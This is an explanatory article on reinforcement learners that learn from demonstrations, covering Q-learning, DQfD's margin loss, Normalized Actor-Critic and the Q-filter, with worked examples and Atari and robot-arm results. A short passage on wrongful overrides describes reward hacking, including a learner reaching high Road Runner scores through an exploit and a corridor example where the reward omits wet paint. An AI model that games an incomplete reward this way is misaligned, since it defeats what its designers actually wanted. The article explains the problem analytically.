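# Overriding demonstrator actions with the learner's own value estimates

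## Demonstrators, critics and what an override is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, uses trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Many learners also take guidance from the actions of a demonstrator, a person or another program doing the same task. These actions can conflict with the learner's own estimates of future reward, as when the demonstrator turns left in a recording but the learner estimates a higher reward for turning right. Engineers have built several kinds of rules for settling such conflicts, and the learner overrides the demonstrator when the rule selects the learner's estimate. Whether overriding helps depends mostly on how accurate that estimate is.

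### States, rewards and the Q-function

At each step the learner observes a state s (such as a screen image or the joint angles of a robot arm), takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy.

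Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example. Picture a vertical corridor of five cells, where the only actions are up and down. Entering either end cell finishes the episode, meaning one attempt at the task. Entering the bottom cell pays 1 and everything else pays 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, and the best possible play after the first move, the three inner cells have these Q-values:

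| Cell | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| Top inner cell | 0 | 0.81 |
| Middle cell | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Bottom inner cell | 0.81 | 1.00 |

From the middle cell, going down reaches the reward on the second step, so one discount applies and the value is 0.9. Going up first means coming back, so the reward arrives on the fourth step and the value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of what the current policy would do in the same state, so the advantage of going up is about 0.73 − 0.9 = −0.17.

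The designer chooses the discount factor γ, which affects how well the learner can compare actions by their Q-values. At γ = 0, only the last move before the goal has any value. At γ = 1, moving up and moving down from the middle cell are both worth 1, so the Q-function does not favor the short route.

### How a learner estimates Q

The learner doesn't start with that table. It starts with a guess, for instance all zeros, and corrects one entry after each step with the Bellman update:

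Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here η is a step size and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a new one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. In the corridor, with η = 1, the first episode that reaches the goal changes only the value of moving down from the bottom inner cell, which becomes 1. On the next pass the middle cell gets 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and on the pass after that the top inner cell gets 0.81, so value spreads backwards from the reward. Until the first success, every new estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so nothing changes.

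The update works no matter who chose the action, so Q-learning, the algorithm built on it, can learn from another system's logs, as Murphy points out. It can learn from demonstrations in the same way. Many learners keep a replay buffer, a store of past (s, a, r, s′) records from which they draw random training batches. Demonstrations can go into that buffer or a separate one.

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) state in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that Q-learning is sure to arrive at the right values as long as the data keep covering every action in every state. But a demonstrator who is trying to do the task well covers very few of these combinations.

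Images and joint angles give far too many states for a table, so a neural network learns the Q-function instead. This network is the critic. Motor commands vary continuously, so the learner can't check every possible command to find the one with the highest value. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network, the actor, to output an action directly. In Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, a well-known version, the critic learns from the Bellman update, using the actor's action in place of the maximizing one. Training also adjusts the actor's parameters to raise the critic's value for the actor's output. In the basic algorithm the actor has no other training signal, so errors in the critic can lead it to choose bad actions.

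### Why learners get demonstrations, and why copying them falls short

Designers often choose a sparse reward, which is zero almost everywhere except at success. Such a reward is easy to specify but hard to learn from. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks, rewarding it only when every block was in place. An arm moving at random almost never grasps a block, let alone stacks one. Without demonstrations, their learner succeeded 0% of the time, even on two blocks and even with a technique that relabels failed attempts as successes at some other goal. It was in the same position as the corridor learner before its first success.

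Another reason is that random trials on physical robots can be hazardous and costly, as Welte and Rayyes (2025) note in their survey, *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*. Trial and error can also be very slow, even when it eventually works. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) gave a learner a few recorded episodes of human play on each of 42 Atari games. A strong learner without the recordings needed 83 million steps on average to catch up with it.

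The standard way to copy a demonstrator is behavior cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. It needs no reward. For continuous actions, the loss can be as simple as the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one.

In cloning, small errors compound. A clone that drifts slightly off course reaches states the demonstrator never visited, where it has no recorded action to copy, and drifts further. Researchers call this covariate shift. The loss also penalizes errors of equal size equally, but *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) stresses that the same deviation may be harmless in one state and ruin the task in another. A one-centimeter error matters much more when a gripper closes on a block than when it crosses open air. In the stacking experiment, Nair and colleagues' best clone stacked two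 blocks 65% of the time and three blocks 1% of the time.

Welte and Rayyes review one remedy, live correction, in which a human watches the robot run and steps in when it errs. This supplies the missing actions in exactly the states the robot reaches. A mentor is a demonstrator whom the learner can ask to act. Mentors are hard to provide because they have to be present during training, and most learners have only recordings.

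The other weakness is that the cloning loss is lowest when the learner copies the demonstrator exactly, and an exact copy earns only the demonstrator's return. Demonstrators are often mediocre. In one task that Nair and colleagues studied, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, only 7 of the 100 human demonstrations succeeded. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) likewise assumes that the demonstrations come from an unknown policy that may be suboptimal.

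Combining demonstrations with reward can beat using either alone. With both, the stacking arm reached 99% on two blocks and on three. On Atari, pure imitation scored below the human in every game, while the combined learner of Hester and colleagues outscored the best human episode in 14 of the 42 games. But a learner that is free to depart from the demonstrator does not always do better. In 13 of the games, the combined learner failed to beat even the worst human episode.

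### Override and wrongful override

An override occurs when the learner stops copying the demonstrator's action, or acts differently, because its value estimate or its training rule favors another action. Differences with other causes don't count, such as when a clone misses the recorded action because it fits the data poorly, or when a learner tries a random action to explore.

An override is wrongful when the demonstrator's action was better than the learner's. Suppose the demonstrator goes down from the middle cell of the corridor, but a badly trained critic estimates the value of going up at 0.95. The learner goes up and loses about 0.17 of return. If instead the demonstrator mistakenly goes up and the critic's values are correct, the override improves the return. The learner can't tell these cases apart from its own value estimates, because in both the critic assigns a higher value to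 the learner's action.

An estimate can misjudge the reward to come, as in the corridor example, or it can be wrong about actions that are rare or absent in the critic's data, which is called extrapolation error. Nair and colleagues ran into an early case of the second problem when they cloned human demonstrations into an actor and then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The critic was untrained, and since the critic steers the actor, the first round of training destroyed what the actor had learned. The final success rates, 65% and 1%, were no better than with cloning alone. Training the critic beforehand on stored data didn't help either, because it still had no experience of what the learner itself would do. That points to extrapolation error, which is the reason *QF3* (2026) keeps the actor close to recorded actions.

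Missing information can cause the same kind of mistake. Hester and colleagues suggest that human players may rely on information that the learner's state doesn't contain. A critic can't account for a move's benefit when that benefit depends on something outside its input.

The critic's estimate can also be accurate when the reward leaves something out. Suppose the demonstrator turns back because there is wet paint on the floor at the bottom of the corridor, and the reward doesn't account for the paint. The critic's 0.9 for going down is exactly correct, but going down is still the wrong thing to do. Murphy describes this general problem as reward hacking, in which a learner can maximize the reward it was given without doing what the user wanted.

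Atari games provide a mild example. Learners of that period commonly trained with every reward clipped to at most 1, so in Private Eye an action worth 25,000 points looked the same as one worth 10. Such a learner would have no reason to follow a human toward the larger reward, and discounting would favor whichever came sooner. Hester and colleagues fixed this by replacing each reward with the logarithm of one plus its size, keeping the sign, which turns 25,000 and 10 into about 10.1 and 2.4. Road Runner is harder to classify because learners typically reach superhuman scores there through an exploit that looks nothing like human play. That override is a success if only the score matters, but not if the designer wanted the learner to play roughly as people do.

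The two failures need different remedies. If the critic misjudges future reward, more data and better training can reduce the error, and an experimenter can detect it because the learner's return falls below the demonstrator's. If the reward omits something the demonstrator respects, a better critic only makes the learner depart from the demonstrator more reliably, and the measured return rises.

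### Where value displaces the demonstrator

An override can enter at five places, most of them in training. During training, the demonstrator's influence on the policy weakens over many updates, and there may be no single moment of decision.

- Inside the value function, a margin loss pushes the critic to score the demonstrator's action above every alternative, and the learner departs where the evidence from rewards outweighs that push.
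- As a filter on the loss, the Q-filter of Nair and colleagues applies the cloning loss to a demonstrated action only if the critic rates it above the actor's action.
- As a weight, the estimated advantage of each demonstrated action sets how strongly the policy copies it, so that poor actions fade from the training signal without a sharp cutoff.
- Through a schedule, annealing shrinks the weight of the imitation loss over the course of training, and reward takes over at a pace that may have nothing to do with how accurate the critic has become.
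- At the moment of acting, an imitation policy and the learner's own actor each propose an action, and the learner executes the one with the higher value from the critic.

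## Margin losses that rank the demonstrator's action first

Deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), which Hester and colleagues applied to Atari games, has a critic but no actor. The learner plays the action with the highest Q-value, except for the 1% of moves it picks at random. So it overrides the human whenever another action has a higher Q-value than the human's. To make it imitate the human, the designers had to shape the Q-values directly.

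### Training on the recordings alone

Training begins before the learner has played at all. For 750,000 updates it draws small batches of transitions from the human recordings and adjusts the critic to reduce a sum of four losses:

J(Q) = J_DQ(Q) + λ₁ J_n(Q) + λ₂ J_E(Q) + λ₃ J_L2(Q)

- J_DQ is the squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman update, with one refinement. The critic picks the best next action, but an older copy of the critic, refreshed every 10,000 steps, supplies that action's value. This reduces the upward bias that comes from taking a maximum over noisy estimates.
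- J_n is the same kind of gap measured over ten steps. Its target adds up ten recorded rewards, with discounting, and uses the critic's estimate only for what follows them. Value then travels from a reward back to the moves that led to it much faster than one step at a time.
- J_E is the margin loss.
- J_L2 penalizes large network weights, because a network can easily overfit a few recorded games.

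J_n and J_E each have a weight of 1, and J_L2 has a weight of 0.00001. The margin loss has this form:

J_E(Q) = max_a [ Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a) ] − Q(s,a_E)

Here a_E is the action the demonstrator took in state s, and l(a_E,a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The loss is the highest value among all the actions, after adding 0.8 to each action the demonstrator did not take, minus the value of the demonstrated action. If the demonstrated action's value exceeds every other action's by at least 0.8, the loss is zero. Otherwise, reducing the loss raises the demonstrated action's value and lowers that of the highest-valued alternative.

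The corridor from the previous section shows why this loss is necessary. Suppose the recordings contain only a demonstrator walking down. The critic has no data on moving up, but its neural network still outputs a value for it, which no reward has ever influenced. Hester and colleagues call such values ungrounded. Suppose the value of going up from the middle cell starts at 3. When the learner updates the value of going down from the top inner cell, the Bellman update takes the best value in the middle cell, which is 3, and the new estimate is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, although no policy in this corridor can earn more than 1. In a longer corridor the error would keep spreading backwards, and the recordings could never correct it, because the demonstrator never goes up.

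The margin loss lowers the estimated value of going up from 3 to 0.1 or less, because going down is worth 0.9. This is now too low, since the true value is 0.73. In effect, the designers fill the gap in the data by assuming that any action the demonstrator didn't take is worse by a fixed amount.

A critic trained only on the margin loss would be a poor starting point for learning from rewards, because the loss compares actions within one state and so doesn't link the values of successive states.

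### Keeping the demonstrations during play

After pre-training, the learner starts playing and adds its own transitions to the replay buffer. When the buffer is full, the learner overwrites the oldest of these transitions but never the demonstrations. The margin loss still applies only to the demonstrations.

Prioritized replay sets the mix of demonstrations and the learner's own transitions. The learner draws each transition with a probability proportional to (|δ| + ε)^0.4, where δ is the transition's most recent Bellman error, so it revisits transitions with larger errors more often. The constant ε is 1 for demonstrations and 0.001 for the learner's own transitions. If both have an error of zero, a demonstration is about 16 times as likely to be drawn as one of the learner's own transitions. If both have an error of 1, it is only about 1.3 times as likely.

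The pressure to imitate therefore has no built-in end. The share of demonstrations in the training batches levelled off in most games, but it grew as training went on in Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge, two of the hardest.

### A disagreement in numbers

Suppose that the true values in some state are 2.0 for the demonstrated action and 2.5 for another action, so that the demonstrator has made a mistake. Write q_E and q_O for the critic's two estimates. The critic minimizes half of each squared error plus λ times the margin loss:

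½(q_E − 2.0)² + ½(q_O − 2.5)² + λ max(0, q_O + 0.8 − q_E)

Until the margin is met, the last term raises q_E and lowers q_O, with a gradient of magnitude λ on each. The minimum is then at q_E = 2.0 + λ and q_O = 2.5 − λ.

| Loss weight λ | Demonstrated action | Other action | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | Other |
| 0.10 | 2.10 | 2.40 | Other |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | Tie |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | Demonstrated |
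| 0.65 or more | 2.65 | 1.85 | Demonstrated |

The demonstrated action ranks first once λ exceeds 0.25. At 0.65 the margin is met and the values stop moving. In general, the other action wins only if its true lead is greater than 2λ. The size of the margin doesn't affect which action comes first, as long as it is above zero. It only affects how far apart the two values can end up. (DQfD gives its squared errors more weight than one half, so its thresholds are different, but the same trade-off applies.)

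The margin loss lowers the other action's value by less when the learner has more evidence about that action. If the learner has tried it often enough for its squared error to count double, the reduction is only λ/2. But a learner that ranks the demonstrated action first will seldom try the other one. If it moves at random 1% of the time, choosing evenly among the 18 Atari actions, it tries a particular alternative about once in 1,800 visits to the state.

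Now suppose the 2.5 is an overestimate and the other action is really worth 1.5. Nothing in the table changes, because the margin loss depends only on the critic's values and the recorded action. The loss resists the override as strongly as before, but the override it prevents is now a mistake rather than an improvement.

### The Atari experiments

To test DQfD, Hester and colleagues had a human play each of 42 randomly selected games between three and twelve times. Each play lasted until the game ended or 20 minutes had passed. This produced between 5,574 and 75,472 transitions per game. The learner saw the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 gray pixels. The team compared DQfD with a pure imitator and with a strong learner that had no demonstrations, and ran each method four times per game.

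The demonstrations gave DQfD a large early lead. Over the first million steps it beat the learner without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games. In 31 games it even started out ahead of the pure imitator, which Hester and colleagues put down to the Bellman losses helping it generalize from the recordings. The lead often didn't last. Going by each learner's best stretch of 3 million steps, the published scores put the learner without demonstrations ahead in 22 of the 42 games, though often by very little. These five games show the range:

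| Game | Best demonstration | DQfD | Without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 22,400 | 920,214 | 303,375 |
| Hero | 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 |
| Gopher | 22,520 | 7,810 | 12,003 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 |

DQfD is credited with beating the best demonstration in 14 games, including Amidar. But the score table lists DQfD at 2,325 on Amidar and the best demonstration at 2,341, so 13 may be the fairer count.

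Hester and colleagues also tested DQfD with parts removed in two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert. Without the margin loss, the learner started much lower and improved more slowly, as the argument about ungrounded values predicts. Removing the ten-step loss hurt early performance nearly as much. Three older ways of using the same recordings also did worse than the full method in both games. Two only put the demonstrations in the replay buffer, while the third used a different kind of supervised loss and did much better than those two. So some supervised loss seems to matter a lot, at least in these two games, which they chose because DQfD had set records in them.

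### Whether the learner can surpass the demonstrator

Nair and colleagues object that the margin loss can make it impossible to improve on the demonstrator. The worked example supports this for any single recorded state, since a better action still ranks second unless its value exceeds that of the demonstrator's action by enough. But the objection is too strong for whole games. In Atlantis, DQfD scored 41 times as much as the best human episode. Some gaps in value are large enough to overcome the margin loss, and the loss applies only to recorded states, so the learner can still improve on the demonstrator in other states.

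Video Pinball looks more like the failure Nair and colleagues describe. The human was mediocre, the learner without demonstrations scored three times as much, and DQfD finished below both. But Gopher doesn't fit their objection well. The best human episode there scored well above the unaided learner, so the demonstrations pulled toward better play, yet DQfD still ended up lower. One possible reason is that the network often couldn't learn what the human was doing. Hester and colleagues report that in most games pure imitation failed to reproduce all of the human's choices, even on its training recordings.

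Neither game's results show the effect of the margin loss alone, because DQfD differs from the unaided learner in several other ways. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) came closer to isolating that effect. Its learner, Ape-X DQfD, collects experience from 128 copies of the game at once. It skips pre-training, fills a quarter of every batch with demonstrations, and applies the margin loss only to the best human episode. The other human episodes still train the critic through the Bellman loss.

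In a test on six games, removing the margin loss made no significant difference to performance. Removing the demonstrations severely reduced performance on the games with sparse rewards, so in this design the demonstrations helped mainly by giving the critic examples of where the rewards were. Pohlen and colleagues think the margin loss had so little effect because they applied it to only one episode.

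A larger version of Ape-X DQfD matched or beat the best human episode in 34 games, compared with 13 for the original DQfD. A similar parallel learner with no demonstrations did so in 31. Far more experience and a better learning algorithm probably explain most of the increase from 13 to 34.

### Lowering undemonstrated values without an imitation loss

In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) tried to keep the margin loss's useful effect of lowering the values of untried actions, but without ignoring rewards as that loss does. Their method, Normalized Actor-Critic, uses one reinforcement learning objective for both the recordings and the learner's own play, with no separate imitation loss.

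The method derives its policy directly from the Q-values. It first computes a smoothed maximum over the actions,

V(s) = α log Σ_a exp( Q(s,a)/α )

and then plays each action with probability π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s))/α ). The constant α sets how random the policy is. For a recorded transition, the target is Q̂ = r + γV(s′), and the main update moves the network's parameters in the direction

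( ∇Q(s,a) − ∇V(s) ) · ( Q̂ − Q(s,a) )

where ∇ stands for the change in parameters that would raise the quantity after it. Ordinary Q-learning of this smoothed kind has only the ∇Q term. Subtracting ∇V makes the actions compete. Take two actions with equal values, so that each has probability ½, and suppose the demonstrated one turns out better than its estimate by 1. Apart from the step size, the update raises its value by ½ and lowers the other action's value by ½. If the demonstrated action turns out worse than its estimate by 1, the signs flip, so its value falls and the other action's value rises. (A second term in the update keeps V(s) itself near its target.)

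DQfD's margin loss raises an action's value because the demonstrator took it. Normalized Actor-Critic differs mainly in that it raises the value because the action led to a higher return than the critic expected. Where there is no evidence either way, it leaves the demonstrated action ranked first.

The derivation isn't fully rigorous. Strictly, the learner should reweight each recorded action by how likely its own policy is to take it, relative to the demonstrator's. Gao and colleagues left out this reweighting because they found that it consistently made results worse.

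Their simplest test is a small grid with water hazards, a reward of 1 at the goal and two routes to it. The demonstrations showed only the longer route. After training on them, both DQfD and Normalized Actor-Critic took that route because they had no information about the shorter one. Once they could explore, Normalized Actor-Critic switched to the shorter route, but DQfD never did, for the reason shown in the worked example. Only discounting makes the routes differ in value, so the gap is a small fraction of 1, and a modest loss weight is enough to keep the demonstrated route ranked first.

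The tests with corrupted demonstrations used Torcs, a car racing simulator. A trained driving agent produced the recordings, but in 30%, 50% or 80% of cases Gao and colleagues replaced its action with the one its own critic rated worst. They made these replacements while the car was moving, so each error also affected what came next. At 30%, behavior cloning's performance fell most, DQfD's also fell sharply, and Normalized Actor-Critic outperformed both. The results at 50% and 80% were similar.

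With about 150,000 transitions from three non-expert human players, DQfD was ahead at first, but Normalized Actor-Critic soon overtook it. With only 10,000 transitions from a trained driver, Normalized Actor-Critic only matched the supervised methods.

Torcs suits this method well. The car receives a reward at every step, which rises with speed along the lane and drops to −10 when the car takes damage, so a deliberately terrible action soon shows up in the recorded rewards. In block stacking, where the reward comes only at the end, the method would have much less information to learn from. The method also gives up the protection that the margin loss provides by accident. If the critic overrates some other action, no term in the objective favors the demonstrator's action simply because the demonstrator chose it.

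### Margin losses in recent work

The margin loss ranks a finite set of actions, but motor commands are continuous. *Continuous Control with Coarse-to-fine Reinforcement Learning* (2024) solves this by dividing the range of each command into a few bins, choosing the bin with the highest Q-value, and repeating the process within that bin. At every level, a margin loss pushes the Q-value of the demonstrator's bin above those of the other bins.

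The learner also relabels its own successful episodes as demonstrations, which partly answers the objection about surpassing the demonstrator. If the human and the learner both succeed from the same state with different actions, the loss pushes each action's value above the other's. When the two actions appear equally often, these pushes cancel, and their ranking depends only on rewards as long as their values are within the margin.

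In *Coarse-to-fine Q-Network with Action Sequence for Data-Efficient Robot Learning*, Seo and Abbeel (2024) extended the design to sequences of actions and tested it on 45 simulated robot tasks. They gave the margin loss ten times the weight of the reinforcement learning loss. On the 25 humanoid tasks, they first replayed the human recordings and applied the margin loss only to those that succeeded. A version trained only to imitate successful episodes did significantly worse, so the rewards still mattered despite the margin loss's larger weight.

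Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Suboptimal Data in Continuous Control via Auto-Regressive Soft Q-Network*, apply a margin to advantages instead of raw values. On a benchmark that includes non-expert recordings, their learner averaged 1.62 times the performance of the best earlier method of its type. They attribute the gain to how their critic handles dependencies between the parts of an action. Their margin loss still favors every recorded action, whether its reward was high or low.

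Others have changed the loss itself. *Adaptive action supervision in reinforcement learning from real-world multi-agent demonstrations* (Fujii, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2023) models football players from tracking data and replaces the margin with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. Cross-entropy converts the Q-values into probabilities and penalizes a low probability for the demonstrated action. In the worked example, λ would have to be above 0.5, rather than 0.25, to put the demonstrated action first. The loss also keeps raising the demonstrated action's Q-value relative to the others, because the probability never quite reaches 1. *ReNCE* (2026), a method for training language models to reason, has no demonstrator but uses a margin that depends on reward. The better an alternative scored, the smaller its margin, whereas DQfD uses a fixed margin of 0.8 however good the alternative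 is.

Some recent methods use demonstrations without ranking actions in this way. *XQCfD* (2026) uses them on 11 robot tasks with sparse rewards for cloning before training, filling the replay buffer and setting the scale of the rewards. In *Fill in the Blanks* (2025), demonstrations supply initial value estimates. Even suboptimal demonstrations help if they succeed, though they can slow learning. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) uses the nearest demonstrated action to bound the value of an undemonstrated one.

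Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, study a simulated car stuck behind two slow ones. Their demonstrator is a simple program that drops back, changes lane and overtakes. Dropping back lowers the reward at first, so a learner exploring alone tends to stop doing it. They use the program to supply extra training samples, which start at a share of 0.6, and to loosely constrain the policy to its actions early in training.

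Another option is to keep the margin loss but apply it in fewer states. Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues (2018), in *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration*, let the learner ask a mentor for an action when its value estimates are unusually uncertain, and apply the loss to the mentor's answers.

The Q-filter of Nair and colleagues could also limit where the margin loss applies. In the worked example, it would switch the loss off once the critic's estimates were 2.0 and 2.5, and the learner would depart from the demonstrator for any λ. The filter would switch the loss off even if the 2.5 were an overestimate.

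## The Q-filter: copying only where the critic prefers the demonstrator

DQfD's margin loss favors every recorded action, whether or not it was good. Nair and colleagues wanted a robot arm to copy only the good actions, so their Q-filter applies the cloning loss to a demonstrated action only if the critic assigns it a higher value than the action the actor would take in the same state.

### How the learner uses the demonstrations

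The learner combines Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient with hindsight experience replay, which stores each episode twice, once with the real goal and once with the final state as the goal. If a puck stops 20 centimeters short of its target, the second copy records a successful slide to the place where it stopped.

The demonstrations have a buffer of their own. For each update, the learner draws 1,024 transitions from its own experience and another 128 from the demonstrations. All of them train the critic and contribute to the actor's usual gradient. The 128 demonstrated transitions also enter a cloning loss:

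L_BC = Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖² · 1[ Q(sᵢ,aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ,π(sᵢ)) ]

Here aᵢ is the demonstrator's action in state sᵢ and π(sᵢ) is the actor's. The last factor is the Q-filter, which equals 1 if the inequality in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The actor's parameters then move in the direction

λ₁ ∇J − λ₂ ∇L_BC

where J is the critic's average value for the actor's actions, λ₁ is 0.001 and λ₂ is 1/128. Dividing the sum over 128 demonstrations by 128 turns it into an average, so the cloning loss has 1,000 times the weight of the critic's value wherever the filter lets it through. Without the filter, a loss this heavy would tie the actor to the demonstrations and keep it from improving much on them.

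### One update with each outcome

Suppose a single command sets the gripper's sideways speed, on a scale from −1 to 1. The demonstrator chose 0.6 and the actor outputs 0.2. The reward is −1 at every step until the object is in place, so a value of −8 means roughly eight or nine more steps. The table shows one update on this state alone, with a step size of 0.1, treating the output as the actor's only parameter.

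| | Critic prefers the demonstrator | Critic prefers the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the demonstrator's 0.6 | −8 | −9 |
| Value of the actor's 0.2 | −10 | −7 |
| Slope of the critic at 0.2 | +5 | −5 |
| Push from the cloning loss | 2 × (0.6 − 0.2) = +0.8 | 0 |
| Push from the critic | 0.001 × 5 = +0.005 | 0.001 × (−5) = −0.005 |
| Actor's new output | 0.2805 | 0.1995 |

When the critic prefers the demonstrator, the cloning loss does nearly all the work, and the actor covers a fifth of the distance to 0.6. When the critic prefers the actor, the cloning push disappears and the policy gradient alone moves the actor, here slightly away from the demonstrator. (Adam, the optimizer that Nair and colleagues used, rescales gradients, so in practice the steps would not stay this small.)

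The filter never pushes the actor away from a rejected action. After a rejection, the direction the actor moves depends only on the critic's slope at the actor's own output. If the critic's values rose from 0.2 to a peak at 0.4 and then fell steeply, the actor would still move toward the demonstrator for a while.

A rejection isn't permanent either, because the demonstration stays in the buffer and the learner repeats the comparison each time it draws that transition. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* argues that these yes-or-no decisions ignore how uncertain both values are and make the actor's gradient jump whenever the filter switches on or off.

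If the critic is wrong in the second case, and the actor's 0.2 is really worth −12, the update wrongly overrides the demonstrator. The learner can still recover, but only after it has tried commands near 0.2 and collected poor returns, which lower its estimate.

### The block-stacking experiments

Nair and colleagues used only 100 demonstrations, which a person recorded in virtual reality by steering a simulated arm at 50 commands per second. Only 7 of the 100 succeeded in the sliding task, but hindsight replay still produced rewards from the failures. The learner converged about twice as fast on sliding, and about four times as fast on pushing a block, as one without demonstrations. It also learned to pick up a block and hold it at a target in the air, which the learner without demonstrations never managed.

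For stacking, the team did some of the filtering by hand, throwing out more than half of the recordings because the demonstrator had knocked over the tower when letting go of a block. The recordings they kept still include some dropped blocks.

The success rates below are for two kinds of reward. The agent gets the sparse reward only when every block is in place, while the step reward rises with each block placed. "Resets" means some training episodes start from a state in the middle of a demonstration, which is easy in simulation but rarely possible on a real robot. The first block starts in position, so a tower of six takes five placements.

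| Blocks and reward | Q-filter method | With resets | Cloning alone | No demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, sparse | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% |
| 3, sparse | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% |
| 4, sparse | 1% | 54% | – | – |
| 4, step | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 5, step | 49% | 50% | – | – |
| 6, step | 4% | 32% | – | – |

Each figure is the median, across training runs, of the best success rate a run reached. Each method had five runs for three blocks and two each for four and five blocks. The large gaps on two and three blocks are convincing, but the 32% on six blocks comes from a single run. Resets helped most on the tallest towers and hurt on the shorter ones. Nair and colleagues suggest that resets hurt because they skew training toward late states and inflate the critic's values.

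The table covers the whole method, so it can't show what the filter contributes. To measure this, Nair and colleagues trained a version that applied the cloning loss to every demonstration. It learned more slowly than the filtered version on three blocks, but the results on taller towers were mixed. They attribute this to the step reward, which gives a stronger signal, so the learner depends less on the demonstrations and flawed ones do less harm.

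Another possible explanation comes from the experiment that removed the cloning loss altogether. On four blocks, the learner then placed one more block and stopped, because continuing risked knocking over the blocks already in place. A critic that undervalues further stacking would also make the filter reject the demonstrator's next move, where the learner most needs to copy it. This is only a guess, since the experiments don't show which demonstrations the filter rejected. They also tested removing the filter only on stacking, so the filter's contribution to the sliding task, which had 93 failed demonstrations, is unknown.

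### Whether the filter turns itself off

Nair and colleagues describe the filter as a natural way to gradually reduce the effect of the demonstrations. Early in training the actor is poor, so the critic should score most demonstrated actions above the actor's, and the learner should copy them. As the actor improves, more of its actions should score higher than the demonstrator's. The cloning loss should then fade without a schedule, and more slowly if the demonstrator is good.

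All of this depends on the critic ranking the two actions correctly. Bøhn, Moe and Johansen (2019), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Suboptimal Guidance*, measured how often the original filter applied the cloning loss on three simulated arm tasks. The share typically started low and settled between 0.3 and 0.5. So the learner copied least at the start, when copying could have helped it most, and it continued copying throughout training.

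They give two reasons. The first is that the two values are nearly equal. Both sides of the inequality assume that the learner takes over after one action, and one action lasts a small fraction of a second. Suppose the learner needs 60 more steps to finish, and copying the demonstrator once would save one of them. With the discount factor of 0.98 that both teams used, the two values are about −34.8 and −35.1, much closer together than the values in the worked example, which differed by 2. The critic has to be accurate to within 1% to rank them correctly. The gap is wider when the action is hard to undo, such as letting go of a block.

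The other reason is that the comparison is biased toward the actor. Training pushes the actor toward actions the critic rates highly, including ones it overrates, whereas the demonstrator chose its actions without regard to the critic. With a half-trained critic, the actor's actions therefore soon look better than the demonstrator's, but Bøhn and colleagues say that they mostly aren't. The same bias explains how an untrained critic ruined a cloned actor in the stacking experiments. Some later filters switch off the cloning loss only when the critic values the actor's action above the demonstrator's by more than a set tolerance.

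These measurements come from a different setup, in which the demonstrator was a program and the learner used TD3, a newer algorithm that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates as its target to limit overestimation. The share might behave differently with human recordings, but the two reasons apply to any learner that compares single short actions using a critic still in training.

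### Adapting the filter to a live controller

Engineers often already have a passable controller for a task. Bøhn and colleagues wrote simple ones by hand, with rules such as moving over the block, lowering the hand and gripping. One reached every test goal in the pick-and-place task, but the one for sliding reached only 21%.

A live controller can supply an action for any state the learner reaches, including states that no recording would contain, so the cloning loss can cover every transition in a batch. This addresses the covariate shift that hampers policies cloned from recorded data. Computing the controller's actions added only about 5% to the training time.

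To fix the comparison, Bøhn and colleagues gave the controller a value function of its own, Q^G, which estimates the return if the controller keeps control until the end. They learned it by running the controller in the simulator, which took fewer than 100,000 steps, and then froze it. The new filter applies the cloning loss when

Q^G(s,a_G) > Q(s,π(s))

where a_G is the controller's action. The learner's critic starts as a copy of Q^G, so that the two sides have comparable scales.

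If the controller in the earlier example would need 50 more steps, the filter now compares about −31.8 with −35.1. The gap grows from 0.3 to 3.3 because it reflects the rest of the episode instead of one action. The left side also stays fixed, so the value the learner has to exceed doesn't change.

With this change, the share of copied actions was much closer to what Nair and colleagues had intended. The learner copied most of the perfect controller's actions and fewer of the weaker controllers' actions, and it copied less as it improved. Over five runs per task, the modified filter led to considerably better performance than the original at pick-and-place, and the same final performance at pushing and sliding.

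Bøhn and colleagues tested whether the new filter's advantage came from the head start that Q^G gives the critic. They gave the original filter's critic the same starting point, which made little difference. Removing the cloning loss from their own method made it perform much worse. These tests suggest that the better comparison explains most of the gain.

The method's lead over an unguided learner, which almost never succeeded, is weaker evidence because earlier teams had solved these tasks without guidance, though slowly and with far more computing power.

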